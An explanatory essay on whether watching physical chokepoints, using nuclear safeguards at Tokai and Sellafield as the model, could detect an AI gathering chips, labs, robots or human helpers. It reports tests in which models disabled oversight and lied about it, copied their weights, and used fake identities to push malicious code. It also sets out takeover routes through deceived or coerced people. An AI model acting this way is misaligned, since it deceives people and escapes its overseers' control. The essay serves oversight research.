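# Can watching physical chokepoints contain an AI that seeks the means to act in the world?

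## What physical chokepoint monitoring is and what it would have to do

Physical chokepoint monitoring means watching the few suppliers, facilities and materials on which a dangerous capability depends, in order to notice when someone is acquiring it. The best-developed example is nuclear monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors into the field since 1962 to check that civilian plutonium and uranium are not used in weapons. Governments also control exports of chemical precursors, dangerous pathogens and, more recently, advanced computer chips. Policy writers have proposed similar controls for artificial intelligence, mostly to keep terrorists from obtaining powerful systems. It is a separate question whether such controls would also reveal an AI system that was gathering the means to act in the world on its own account, and do so early enough for anyone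 to stop it.

### What an AI would have to get from outside

A program running on a computer can calculate, write and send messages. It can do serious harm that way, for instance by disrupting a power grid's control system, but it can affect things beyond its own circuits only through equipment or people. Physical actuation means producing effects in the physical world, through machines, materials or people. An AI that lacked the means for it would have to acquire them.

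Chips come first, because an AI cannot run without them. Running more copies or training a stronger successor takes more chips and a data centre to power and cool them. Biological work needs a laboratory and materials such as synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. Some highly automated laboratories, known as cloud labs, take instructions through software, so the customer never enters the building. An AI could also use robots, vehicles and factory equipment to move and make things. Finally, it could pay, persuade or deceive people, who can operate nearly everything else on the list.

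These means differ a great deal in how easily anyone could watch them. A chokepoint is a supplier, facility or input that a physical capability depends on and that has few substitutes. Monitoring one works only if three conditions hold. The makers must be few enough to inspect, since inspectors could visit three companies but not thirty thousand. No other product can do the job equally well, or watching the makers is pointless. Acquiring or using the thing must also leave a trace. For example, plutonium gives off radiation, a large data centre draws a conspicuous amount of power, and an order for DNA leaves a sequence and an invoice on file. Plutonium and advanced chips do well on all three conditions, while ordinary labour does badly because one worker can usually replace another and an errand looks much the same whoever asked for it.

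### From declaration to response

Monitoring of this kind runs in a cycle. Somebody declares what they hold. An inspector counts it, compares the count with the declaration, and investigates any mismatch. Any mismatch that remains unexplained goes to someone with the power to respond.

A booklet by the IAEA (1985) explains how the agency's checks, called safeguards, work at each type of plant. A state reports the design of its facilities and its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors visit, measure the material, examine seals and camera footage, and compare their results with the state's records. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the measurements and records rarely agree exactly, and the difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF). An anomaly may be a missing item, a damaged seal or two documents that contradict each other. Most anomalies come from innocent recording or measurement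 errors, but IAEA staff follow up each one. Their working assumption is that diversion, which means taking controlled material or equipment from its declared use, has a low but non-zero probability in every country. The agency compares this to airport security, where staff check every bag without suspecting any particular passenger.

When IAEA staff suspect a breach, or cannot verify that no diversion has happened, the Director General informs the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the evidence is strong enough to pursue, and if so informs the member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Governments then decide what to do, and the IAEA cannot force them to act.

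Detection means learning that an acquisition has happened or is under way. Deterrence means that the party under watch holds back because it expects to be caught. Containment means stopping the acquisition, or taking the capability away before anyone can use it. Safeguards aim at both detection and deterrence, but containment depends on governments. The IAEA (2022) lists deterrence as an objective in its safeguards glossary. It expects the risk of early detection to have a significant deterrent effect, and expects that effect to grow with its ability to detect, though it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

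Monitoring an AI would probably have to rely less on deterrence and more on detection. A government considering diverting plutonium has trade, alliances and its own survival to lose, and it knows that inspectors are coming. Nobody knows whether an AI system would weigh exposure in a similar way. A scheme that could not count on deterrence would also need somebody ready to act on an alarm.

### The IAEA's detection goals

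A check is of little use if it finds missing plutonium ten years late or raises an alarm every week. The IAEA's formal objective is therefore the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", and the agency has quantified both terms and the reliability of its checks.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction. The time limit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, in which the agency's goal was one month for plutonium that a state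 had already separated from used reactor fuel.

The other two numbers are the detection probability, which is the chance that a check raises an alarm when a diversion of a given size has happened, and the false alarm rate, which is the chance that it raises one when nobody has diverted anything. For planning its material accounts, the IAEA used a detection probability of 90 to 95% and wanted a false alarm rate below 5%. The goal for separated plutonium is roughly that if 8 kg goes missing, inspectors should notice within a month at least nine times in ten, while raising a false alarm in fewer than one check in twenty.

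Real diversions are rare, so even with a 5% false alarm rate, an alarm taken alone is far more likely to be false than true. Suppose inspectors check 200 plants in a year and one has lost material. At a 95% detection probability they will almost certainly catch it, but they will also get about ten false alarms from the other 199 plants. The cycle therefore needs its investigating step, and the IAEA reports that this follow-up brings the final false alarm rate far below 5%. The work of investigating grows with the number of checks. An inspectorate can look into ten alarms, but a supplier handling a million orders a year at the same error rate would have some 50,000 to look into. This is one reason the nuclear figures do not apply directly to busier trades.

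Technical advisers proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the IAEA describes them as the product of technical and political judgement. Thomas Cochran, who wrote on nuclear weapons for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, objected to the one-month time limit. He argued that a month is too long to wait for a warning, since the IAEA estimates that a state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. He also considered a month much too short for diplomacy, because there would hardly be time for the agency's staff to write their report to the Board, let alone for the Board to go to the Security Council. He added that tight budgets and resistance from member countries made inspections less frequent than the goals called for.

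That objection is more serious than a dispute over the right number of days, because it means a monitoring system can fully meet its detection goal and still fail to contain anything. The goal measures the time to an alarm, and the response takes longer than that. The IAEA at least knows roughly how much plutonium matters, but it is much harder to say how much an AI would need.

### Correctness and completeness

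Suppose the owner of a warehouse declares that it holds 100 crates of a controlled chemical. An inspector counts 100 crates, opens a sample of them and finds the right chemical in each. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because the owner also rents a second warehouse across town and left its 40 crates off the form. Counting the crates in the first warehouse can't reveal the omission. To find the second warehouse, the inspector needs other evidence, such as rental contracts, delivery records or the chemical maker's sales ledger.

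The IAEA spent its first decades mostly on correctness. In a 1985 booklet, it acknowledged that the standard agreement obliged states to submit all their nuclear material but had no specific procedure for checking that the initial list was complete. It called this omission "both noteworthy and easy to understand", because its statute did not allow it to search for clandestine activity. After inspectors learned of undeclared material and sites in some countries, the agency began a reform in 1993 called Programme 93+2. The reform led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

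The distinction still affects what the IAEA can conclude. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force that year. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material.

If an AI were acting against its operators' wishes, the main difficulty would be completeness, meaning whether the declarations covered everything, because the AI would not declare its own activities. Any declarations would have to come from chip makers, DNA suppliers, laboratories and data centre owners, and an inspector would have to infer from their records that something was missing.

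### The case for applying this to AI

The most prominent proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that computing power largely determines what an AI can do, citing a correlation above 95% between the computing power behind a model and its benchmark performance. Few companies can make the chips, they add, and chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects that can be tracked. So they propose licences that name each shipment's recipient, a duty to report resales, inspections, tamper-evident cameras in data centres, and supervised disposal of old chips.

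Hendrycks and colleagues present DNA screening as a model for AI companies, not as a defence against an AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse the dangerous ones. AI companies, they argue, could likewise detect and block malicious requests to their systems. Their chip controls are aimed at what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they list loss of control over AI as a separate danger.

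Applying the proposal to an AI acting alone is thus an extension, and it fits imperfectly. A terrorist group has to get chips from outside, past an export officer. An AI system already runs on chips that a company bought legally and declared, so a perfect inventory could account for every chip while the software on them did something the company never intended. The comparison with plutonium also weakens over time, because better software gets more out of the same chip, while eight kilograms of plutonium gets no closer to being a bomb.

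Physical inputs are still preferable to watch because they can be counted. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the IAEA is the most frequently cited model for international AI governance but argues that it transfers badly, because inspectors can count centrifuges but have no equivalent way to measure what an AI can do. A test can show that a system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Evaluators may also have to be as capable as the AI they are testing, whereas inspectors who count objects need not match the party they inspect. Rost means this as a warning about proposals for an "IAEA for AI", but it is closer to an argument for monitoring chokepoints, since chips and vials of DNA remain countable however clever the system that wants them.

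All of this assumes that a capable system might take steps that nobody authorised. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that losing control of an AI would take sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. Chokepoint monitoring bears on the last of these. In laboratory tests cited in the report, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it. In another cited case, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The report's assessment in February 2026 was that such abilities remained well short of what loss of control would require. It also noted that experts disagree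 widely about the likelihood, with some finding the whole scenario implausible.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press for the approval of malicious code, which a human reviewer refused to approve. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of these actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

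All of these episodes occurred in tests, and no system obtained biological materials, machines or a laboratory. They are evidence that some models will overstep their instructions, but they do not show how far a model would get in the physical world.

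## How much physical capability an AI would need

Nobody has a figure for AI equivalent to the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. Some writers think an AI would need a whole industrial economy, while others think a few commercial purchases might be enough. Still others think it would need very little equipment of its own if it could get people to work for it.

Estimates differ partly because they concern different outcomes. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, an American policy research institute, worked out with two colleagues what an AI would need to cause human extinction. Vermeer lists four requirements in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and be able to carry on without human support. The three concluded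 that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI could take control with far less. Its example is the Dutch, who gave up resisting after losses that the post puts at 1,150 people in a country of 9 million.

The lower bar is the one that matters for designing a monitoring scheme. An AI that could take charge of a society in which people still did most of the work might need much less physical capability, and might appear much earlier, than one that could outlive humanity. A scheme built to detect only the second kind of AI could therefore miss the first.

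### An economy that runs without people

The most demanding answer comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In a January 2026 essay, she proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone to forecast. She means a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supplies and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

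Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to run robots that repaired the power grid and the buildings housing their chips as these wore out. Growth would be easy at first, since more efficient software would fit more copies onto the same hardware. Once those efficiency gains ran out, the AIs would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and deal with the pollution their industry caused.

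Cotra chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. But she says AI systems might take and hold power before then, while they still depend on people for important physical tasks.

She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She defended that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

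Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet very useful mainly because their software is poor, in which case better AI would make existing bodies far more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. He argues that human hands have dense touch sensors and very fine control, and that human bodies can work for decades, whereas a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor can't replace a worker at a sensible cost. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he can't name any major breakthrough they still needed.

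Lee and Cotra also disagreed about whether an AI could acquire the knowledge needed to run chip fabs. Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. His reason was that so much depends on what particular people know about particular machines. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading and by trial and error.

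The part of Cotra and Lee's exchange most useful for monitoring is their disagreement over how many people an AI population would still need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine that number falling to thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee cannot, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. A mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest.

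Forecasts were still far apart at the end of November 2026. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Cotra's milestone is slightly different, but the gap shows how little forecasters agree about how long the preparations would last.

If an AI does need all this, a monitor has a lot to watch. Mines, power stations and fabs are large, take years to build and depend on specialised equipment. Robots also take time to accumulate. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, which is within the range Cotra gave for current production, and double their output every year, they will have made about 1.3 million after seven years and about 160 million after fourteen. An AI trying to build such an economy in secret would be vulnerable throughout,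 since it would still rely on a limited number of data centres that people could disconnect. Chokepoint monitoring is better suited to detecting this build-up than anything else an AI might need, and it could give warning years ahead.

### A few ordinary purchases

Cotra does not think robots are the only route. In the *Asterisk* debate, she said that very capable systems might skip much of today's industry by inventing small machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. She thought it hard to argue that this was very unlikely.

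Yudkowsky (2008) argued in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that a sufficiently intelligent system might develop a powerful new manufacturing technology using services that anyone can buy, without first owning factories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which Yudkowsky is associated, supported the work.

If Yudkowsky is right, there may be no useful equivalent of the 8 kg. The physical evidence would be a few commercial orders of unremarkable size, and the warning might last weeks. Counting would not help much, because a supplier would have to understand what an order was for. DNA suppliers who screen orders try to do something similar for known biological hazards, but the technology he had in mind does not exist yet, so nobody can list its ingredients.

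The main objection is that nobody can invent a new form of life by thought alone. Lee makes it in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligent system would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Lee answers with an argument from the book's early chapters, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow modern AI systems without understanding them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the results. Lee thinks living organisms are like that too. He argues that at some point a designer has to run real experiments to test the predictions, "and that is a slow and error-prone process."

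This is a good objection to the one-week guess, but it is weaker as a general reassurance because it shows that experiments are necessary, not how many. Lee grants that smarter people come up with better experiments, so a much more capable system might need fewer of them. Nobody can measure how many fewer a system well beyond human ability would need until one exists.

A project that needed hundreds of rounds of trial and error would be much easier to monitor than one that worked after a handful of attempts and left hardly any records. The longer project would have to keep buying materials and booking laboratory time, and its failures would leave records along with its successes. If Lee is right about experimentation, testing laboratories may be a better place to watch than the suppliers of any one material, since a new technology could more easily change its materials than do without tests.

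### Power through other people

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a major misconception that an AI would need robots to seize control. A system without them can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks these are enough. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to get millions of others to fight for them, not by physical strength. An AI that could entice or coerce people in the same way would already have people to carry out physical tasks for it.

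Ord imagines an AI that gathers computing power, then money, then human helpers, until it is about as strong as a well-funded criminal organisation. He sees nothing mysterious in this part, because criminals have already done each of these things. He calls the step from there to control of the world more speculative.

Holden Karnofsky puts more weight on the number of AIs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that is no more intelligent than a person but can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. He takes his figures from an earlier report by Cotra. Training such a system would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies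 for one year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

These are deliberately rough assumptions about a system arriving around 2036, and the result changes a lot if either figure does. Karnofsky uses them to estimate the order of magnitude. A workforce of that size could earn a great deal of money and buy property and more computers with it. He imagines AI systems recruiting human allies, through honest promises as well as deceit and threats, and using them to obtain what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where the systems could run servers and factories without anyone switching them off. People would own it on paper, and he thinks the authorities could find it very hard to recognise.

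A monitor would see wages, rents and computing bills like those of millions of businesses. These traces might begin early, with the first person hired, but they would have no characteristic size, and nothing physical would distinguish them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, where people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

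Lee regards an AI's need for human labour as a protection. In the *Asterisk* debate, he accepted that an AI might run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, and said, "I don't think the humans in that scenario would put up with that." In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, he argues that the physicists of the Manhattan Project were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians stayed in charge because they controlled the resources. He thinks a rogue AI would likewise start at a massive material disadvantage to governments and large companies, which could also ask other AI systems for advice.

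That advantage probably counts for a lot against a single system that has just escaped its owner's control. But tens of millions of people can keep an AI running without agreeing to serve it. Technicians at a power station keep data centres supplied simply by going to work, and they would do so whoever controlled those data centres. Their labour would act as a check only if they knew something was wrong and were willing to stop work, even though that would also cut off everyone else's electricity.

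The protection also weakens as the number of indispensable people falls. Cotra said in the debate that once an AI population needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing defectors or people acting under threat would become a serious concern. Lee expects the number to stay high for decades. If he is wrong, the safeguard he describes would disappear gradually, with no obvious point at which anyone would notice.

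### Capability acquired in the open

A robot economy would be hard to build in secret, but it may not have to be secret, because people have strong reasons to build it themselves. Cheap robots and automated factories are useful, so companies can sell them, and customers will help with whatever the machines can't yet do.

All the writers who discuss the point expect strong commercial pressure to automate. Cotra thinks that as soon as AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Even Lee, who doubts that automation would make an existing chip fab much more profitable, agreed that the ability to build more fabs would be profitable.

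Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast AI might expand physical production, describes three stages. People work under AI direction at first, then fully autonomous robot factories take over the physical labour, and finally nanotechnology replaces the factories. The essay stresses that the incentives would be huge, since abundant physical labour could relieve hunger and disease. It estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. So the expansion might begin with ordinary employees following better instructions, well before the number of robots became unusual.

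Karnofsky sees much the same source of danger. He expects that humans will, by default, do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. He thinks even hostile systems would mostly behave well in the meantime, which would bring them more responsibility.

Companies may together build most of what an AI would need to manage without people, even if each of them passes every check. An inspector at one of these companies would find that its chips came with the right export licences and that it has declared all of them. The manufacturer that sold it robots checked its identity and what it would use them for, which is making more robots. Its new power station has planning permission. Because every declaration is correct and complete, the inspector has no mismatch to investigate. The company has done nothing forbidden, and neither have its suppliers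 and competitors.

Inspectors would find no diversion, because the capability comes from the permitted use. Faster or more thorough inspections would produce the same finding.

It would also be hard to tell when the situation had become dangerous. Cotra (2026), in the Planned Obsolescence essay *Six milestones for AI automation*, distinguishes three points an industry might reach. At "adequacy", machines could keep producing something, however badly, with no people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the industry more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Adequacy in the production of AI itself, from chips to power stations, comes close to the minimum for self-sufficiency. But an industry could reach adequacy unobserved, because nobody sends all the workers home to test whether production would continue. Cotra expects adequacy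 in AI research to be hard to recognise for the same reason.

Governments could measure how much the machines still depend on people. In the *Asterisk* debate, Cotra called for a detailed map of AI production showing how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population, and how many of those people could die without affecting it. She would track the number over time. Lee would pay particular attention to how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily their owners can repair them. He thinks rapid progress in other kinds of robot, with few humanoids, would be a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would worry about any automation that took over more of the work.

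Figures like these would be much easier to collect than evidence of a secret plot, because most of the facilities are known and many of their owners publish results. They would not show whether an AI intended harm, since the same factories could support a well-behaved AI or a hostile one. Somebody would also have to set a threshold before the trend looked alarming, then restrict lawful and profitable businesses when they reached it. If robot production doubled every year, the total number ever made would also roughly double every year, so a government that waited until the total was halfway to its limit would have about a year left.

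## Plutonium accounting in Japan and Britain

The accounts at several plutonium plants in Japan and Britain have been off by many times the 8 kg that might make a bomb, sometimes for years, even though plutonium should be one of the easier things to watch and the plants' owners let inspectors in. The operators attribute the gaps to measurement error and to material left in equipment or waste. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it has been slow and expensive.

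Plutonium is harder to account for once it is in a liquid or powder. Fuel leaves a reactor in sealed metal assemblies, which an inspector can count. A reprocessing plant then chops up the assemblies, dissolves the fuel in nitric acid and separates out the plutonium, which makes up about 1% of the fuel. Another kind of plant blends plutonium oxide powder with uranium oxide to make new fuel, called mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. Staff can't count a liquid or a powder, so they have to weigh it, take samples and calculate how much plutonium it contains.

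### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the staff work out the material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − measured closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 495 kg. It should have 45 kg left. The staff stop the process, clean out the equipment and measure 43 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. If they had measured 46 kg, the MUF would be minus 1 kg, and at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

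Some of the error in these figures is random, so that readings come out a little high or a little low, and some is systematic, as when a badly calibrated instrument pushes every reading in the same direction. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) sets out how each kind adds up over *n* similar measurements. Random error in the total grows with the square root of *n*, because highs and lows partly cancel, while systematic error grows in proportion to *n*.

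Whether measurement errors are random or systematic can determine whether accounting works. If a plant handles 7,500 kg of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 75 kg, a typical error of 1% is 0.75 kg per batch. If the errors are all random, the typical error in the year's total is 7.5 kg, just under one significant quantity. If they are all systematic, it is 75 kg, because measuring more batches does not correct a faulty calibration.

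Powder can also stick to equipment and collect in cracks, corners and pores, where the stocktake misses it. Engineers call this residual holdup, and it can build up for years until somebody takes the equipment apart and cleans it. More plutonium leaves with the waste, for instance on the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel, where instruments measure it poorly. Theft, bad calibration and holdup can each produce the same 2 kg MUF, so an inspector can't identify the cause from the MUF alone.

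### The smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect

If nothing were missing, a plant's MUF results over many periods would form a bell curve centred on zero. Their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is roughly the relative measurement error, δ, multiplied by *A*, the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakes.

The IAEA wants no more than 5% false alarms. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so inspectors would set the alarm at that level. If some plutonium really has gone, the whole curve moves up by the amount of the loss. To catch the loss 95% of the time, inspectors need the centre of the shifted curve to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is therefore 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations:

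E = 3.29 × δ × A

A loss half that size would sit exactly at the alarm level and have an even chance of detection.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant planned for northern Japan. He was writing for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons. Miller assumed an error of 1%, the IAEA's figure at the time for reprocessing plants. About 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant between annual stocktakes, so E comes to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Edwin Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) repeated the estimate and checked whether it still held.

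By the same arithmetic, the accounts would be of little help in detecting the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium, or 8 kg. The standard deviation is about 75 kg and the alarm level about 123 kg, so the chance of an alarm would be about 6% with 8 kg missing, compared with 5% with nothing missing.

Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks the IAEA worries too much about false alarms. He argues that people have accepted far more sensitive airport checks since the attacks of September 2001, and would accept more sensitive checks for plutonium too. But *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) points out that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who get too many have learned to ignore them or even switch the system off. Accepting more false alarms would also gain very little at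 a plant of Rokkasho's size. If inspectors accepted a false alarm one year in five, their chance of noticing that 8 kg was missing would still be only about 23%. They would do better to reduce the measurement error, or to find a check that does not depend on it.

The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet the 8 kg goal at such plants, and for a time it judged them by a looser standard based on E, called the accountancy verification goal. Its revised 1991 criteria and the 2001 edition of its glossary omitted the term. Some people thought this meant that standards had been tightened. Lyman suspects that the change also hid how weak the accounting was, since dropping the looser goal did not improve the measurements.

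### Unexplained plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

A plant at Tokai, a village northeast of Tokyo, shows how a problem as routine as residue in equipment can keep inspectors from reaching a conclusion. The plant opened in 1988 to make MOX fuel, and its staff soon noticed an unusual amount of plutonium sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The operator, a state corporation called PNC, worked with the American laboratory at Los Alamos on a system to measure the residue without opening the boxes. The system had an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

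By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was residue, 15% of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. It asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the plutonium directly. PNC resisted, and the dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute made it public. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the residue and replaced old gloveboxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, though Kuperman and colleagues note that this did not mean it was below 8 kg. The announcement came more than two years after the dispute became public, whereas the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

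Tokai also had a store of scrap from decades of making MOX fuel. Press reports in the mid-1990s put its plutonium content at between 100 and 150 kg. Moisture and other impurities interfered with the measurements, so the error on heavily contaminated scrap was between 10 and 50%, compared with the IAEA's standard of 4% for scrap. At 10%, the typical error on 150 kg is 15 kg, and multiplying by 3.29 gives a smallest reliably detectable loss of about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. This uncertainty didn't depend on the plant's throughput, because the scrap was in storage. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme under which the operator would gradually make the scrap uniform enough to sample properly.

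A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had been running since 1977. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than was estimated to be in the spent fuel it received. This gap, called a shipper-receiver difference, was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later the government cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste and 12 kg to the discarded metal tubes, and calculated that another 29 kg had decayed into americium.

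Lyman objected that nobody could know the amounts in the waste so precisely. His objection is fair, but the remaining 59 kg is not very surprising. If 206 kg was nearly 3% of the total, the plant had handled roughly 7,000 kg, and 59 kg is a little under 1% of that, which is about the accepted measurement error. It is also enough for seven bombs, so a discrepancy can be normal for the industry and still be far too large for anyone to say that nothing is missing.

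Missing plutonium is sometimes found. When a French MOX plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. During the clean-up in 2009, workers collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission expected the total to reach 39 kg. The recovered plutonium had not been stolen, but the operator's estimate had been wrong by several bombs' worth for at least five years.

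Britain had its own discrepancy at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in northwest England. An audit published in February 2005 reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg, between three and four significant quantities. Lyman's 2005 paper attributes the figure to the audit of the whole site, while his later paper with Kuperman and Sokolow places it at the MOX plant. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), replied that the figure did not mean any material had left its plants. It called the statistical controls at Thorp, the site's reprocessing plant for modern reactor fuel, "the most advanced in the world".

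### The leak at Thorp

Within three months of that statement, the public learned that plutonium had been leaking inside Thorp since the previous summer.

Staff at Thorp weighed dissolved fuel in a tank and measured its plutonium before separation began. A pipe connection to the tank broke, and by the time a camera inspection found the leak in April 2005, about 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of the sealed cell around the tank. The cell was there to catch leaks, and nothing escaped from it. Nobody was hurt, and the company recovered the liquid.

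Accounts of the leak disagree about how much plutonium it contained. Lyman gives 190 kg, along with 19 tonnes of uranium, from the operator's own inquiry. The official investigation by the Health and Safety Executive, then Britain's safety regulator, arrived at about 160 kg of plutonium and 22 tonnes of uranium, according to *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, Livens and Bodel's case study for the Royal Academy of Engineering. Even the lower plutonium figure amounts to 20 significant quantities.

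According to Thorp's safety documents, staff would detect a leak of this kind within a few days, but they took at least eight months. A float had stuck in the gauge that measured liquid at the bottom of the cell, so the gauge did not register a high level even with 83,000 litres on the floor. Staff later found that tapping the tube freed the float. They had stopped paying attention to the gauge long before, because it had signalled that the level was too low for 85% of its operating time since 2000.

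Staff were also supposed to sample the liquid at the bottom of the cell every three months. Between November 2003 and April 2005 they successfully sampled the main collection point once, in August 2004. That sample contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. Staff should have realised from this that fuel was leaking, but the teams were unsure whose job it was to monitor the results.

In March 2005 BNFL's safeguards department found an abnormal shipper-receiver difference, meaning that the plant's measurements no longer matched the amount of material that should have arrived in the fuel. Accounting succeeded in catching something the safety instruments had missed, and it could do so because it did not rely on them. But more than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown of the plant, as Nuclear Engineering International reported from the operator's inquiry.

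The episode is less encouraging as a test of safeguards. Livens and Bodel explain that the accounts depended on laboratory samples and complex calculations, and could take over a month to produce after a batch of work ended. By the time anyone looked into the discrepancy, many bombs' worth of plutonium had left the process, even though nobody was hiding the loss. Euratom, the European body responsible for checking the plant, had the same one-month goal as the IAEA and could see the operator's accounts, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors had spotted the loss sooner.

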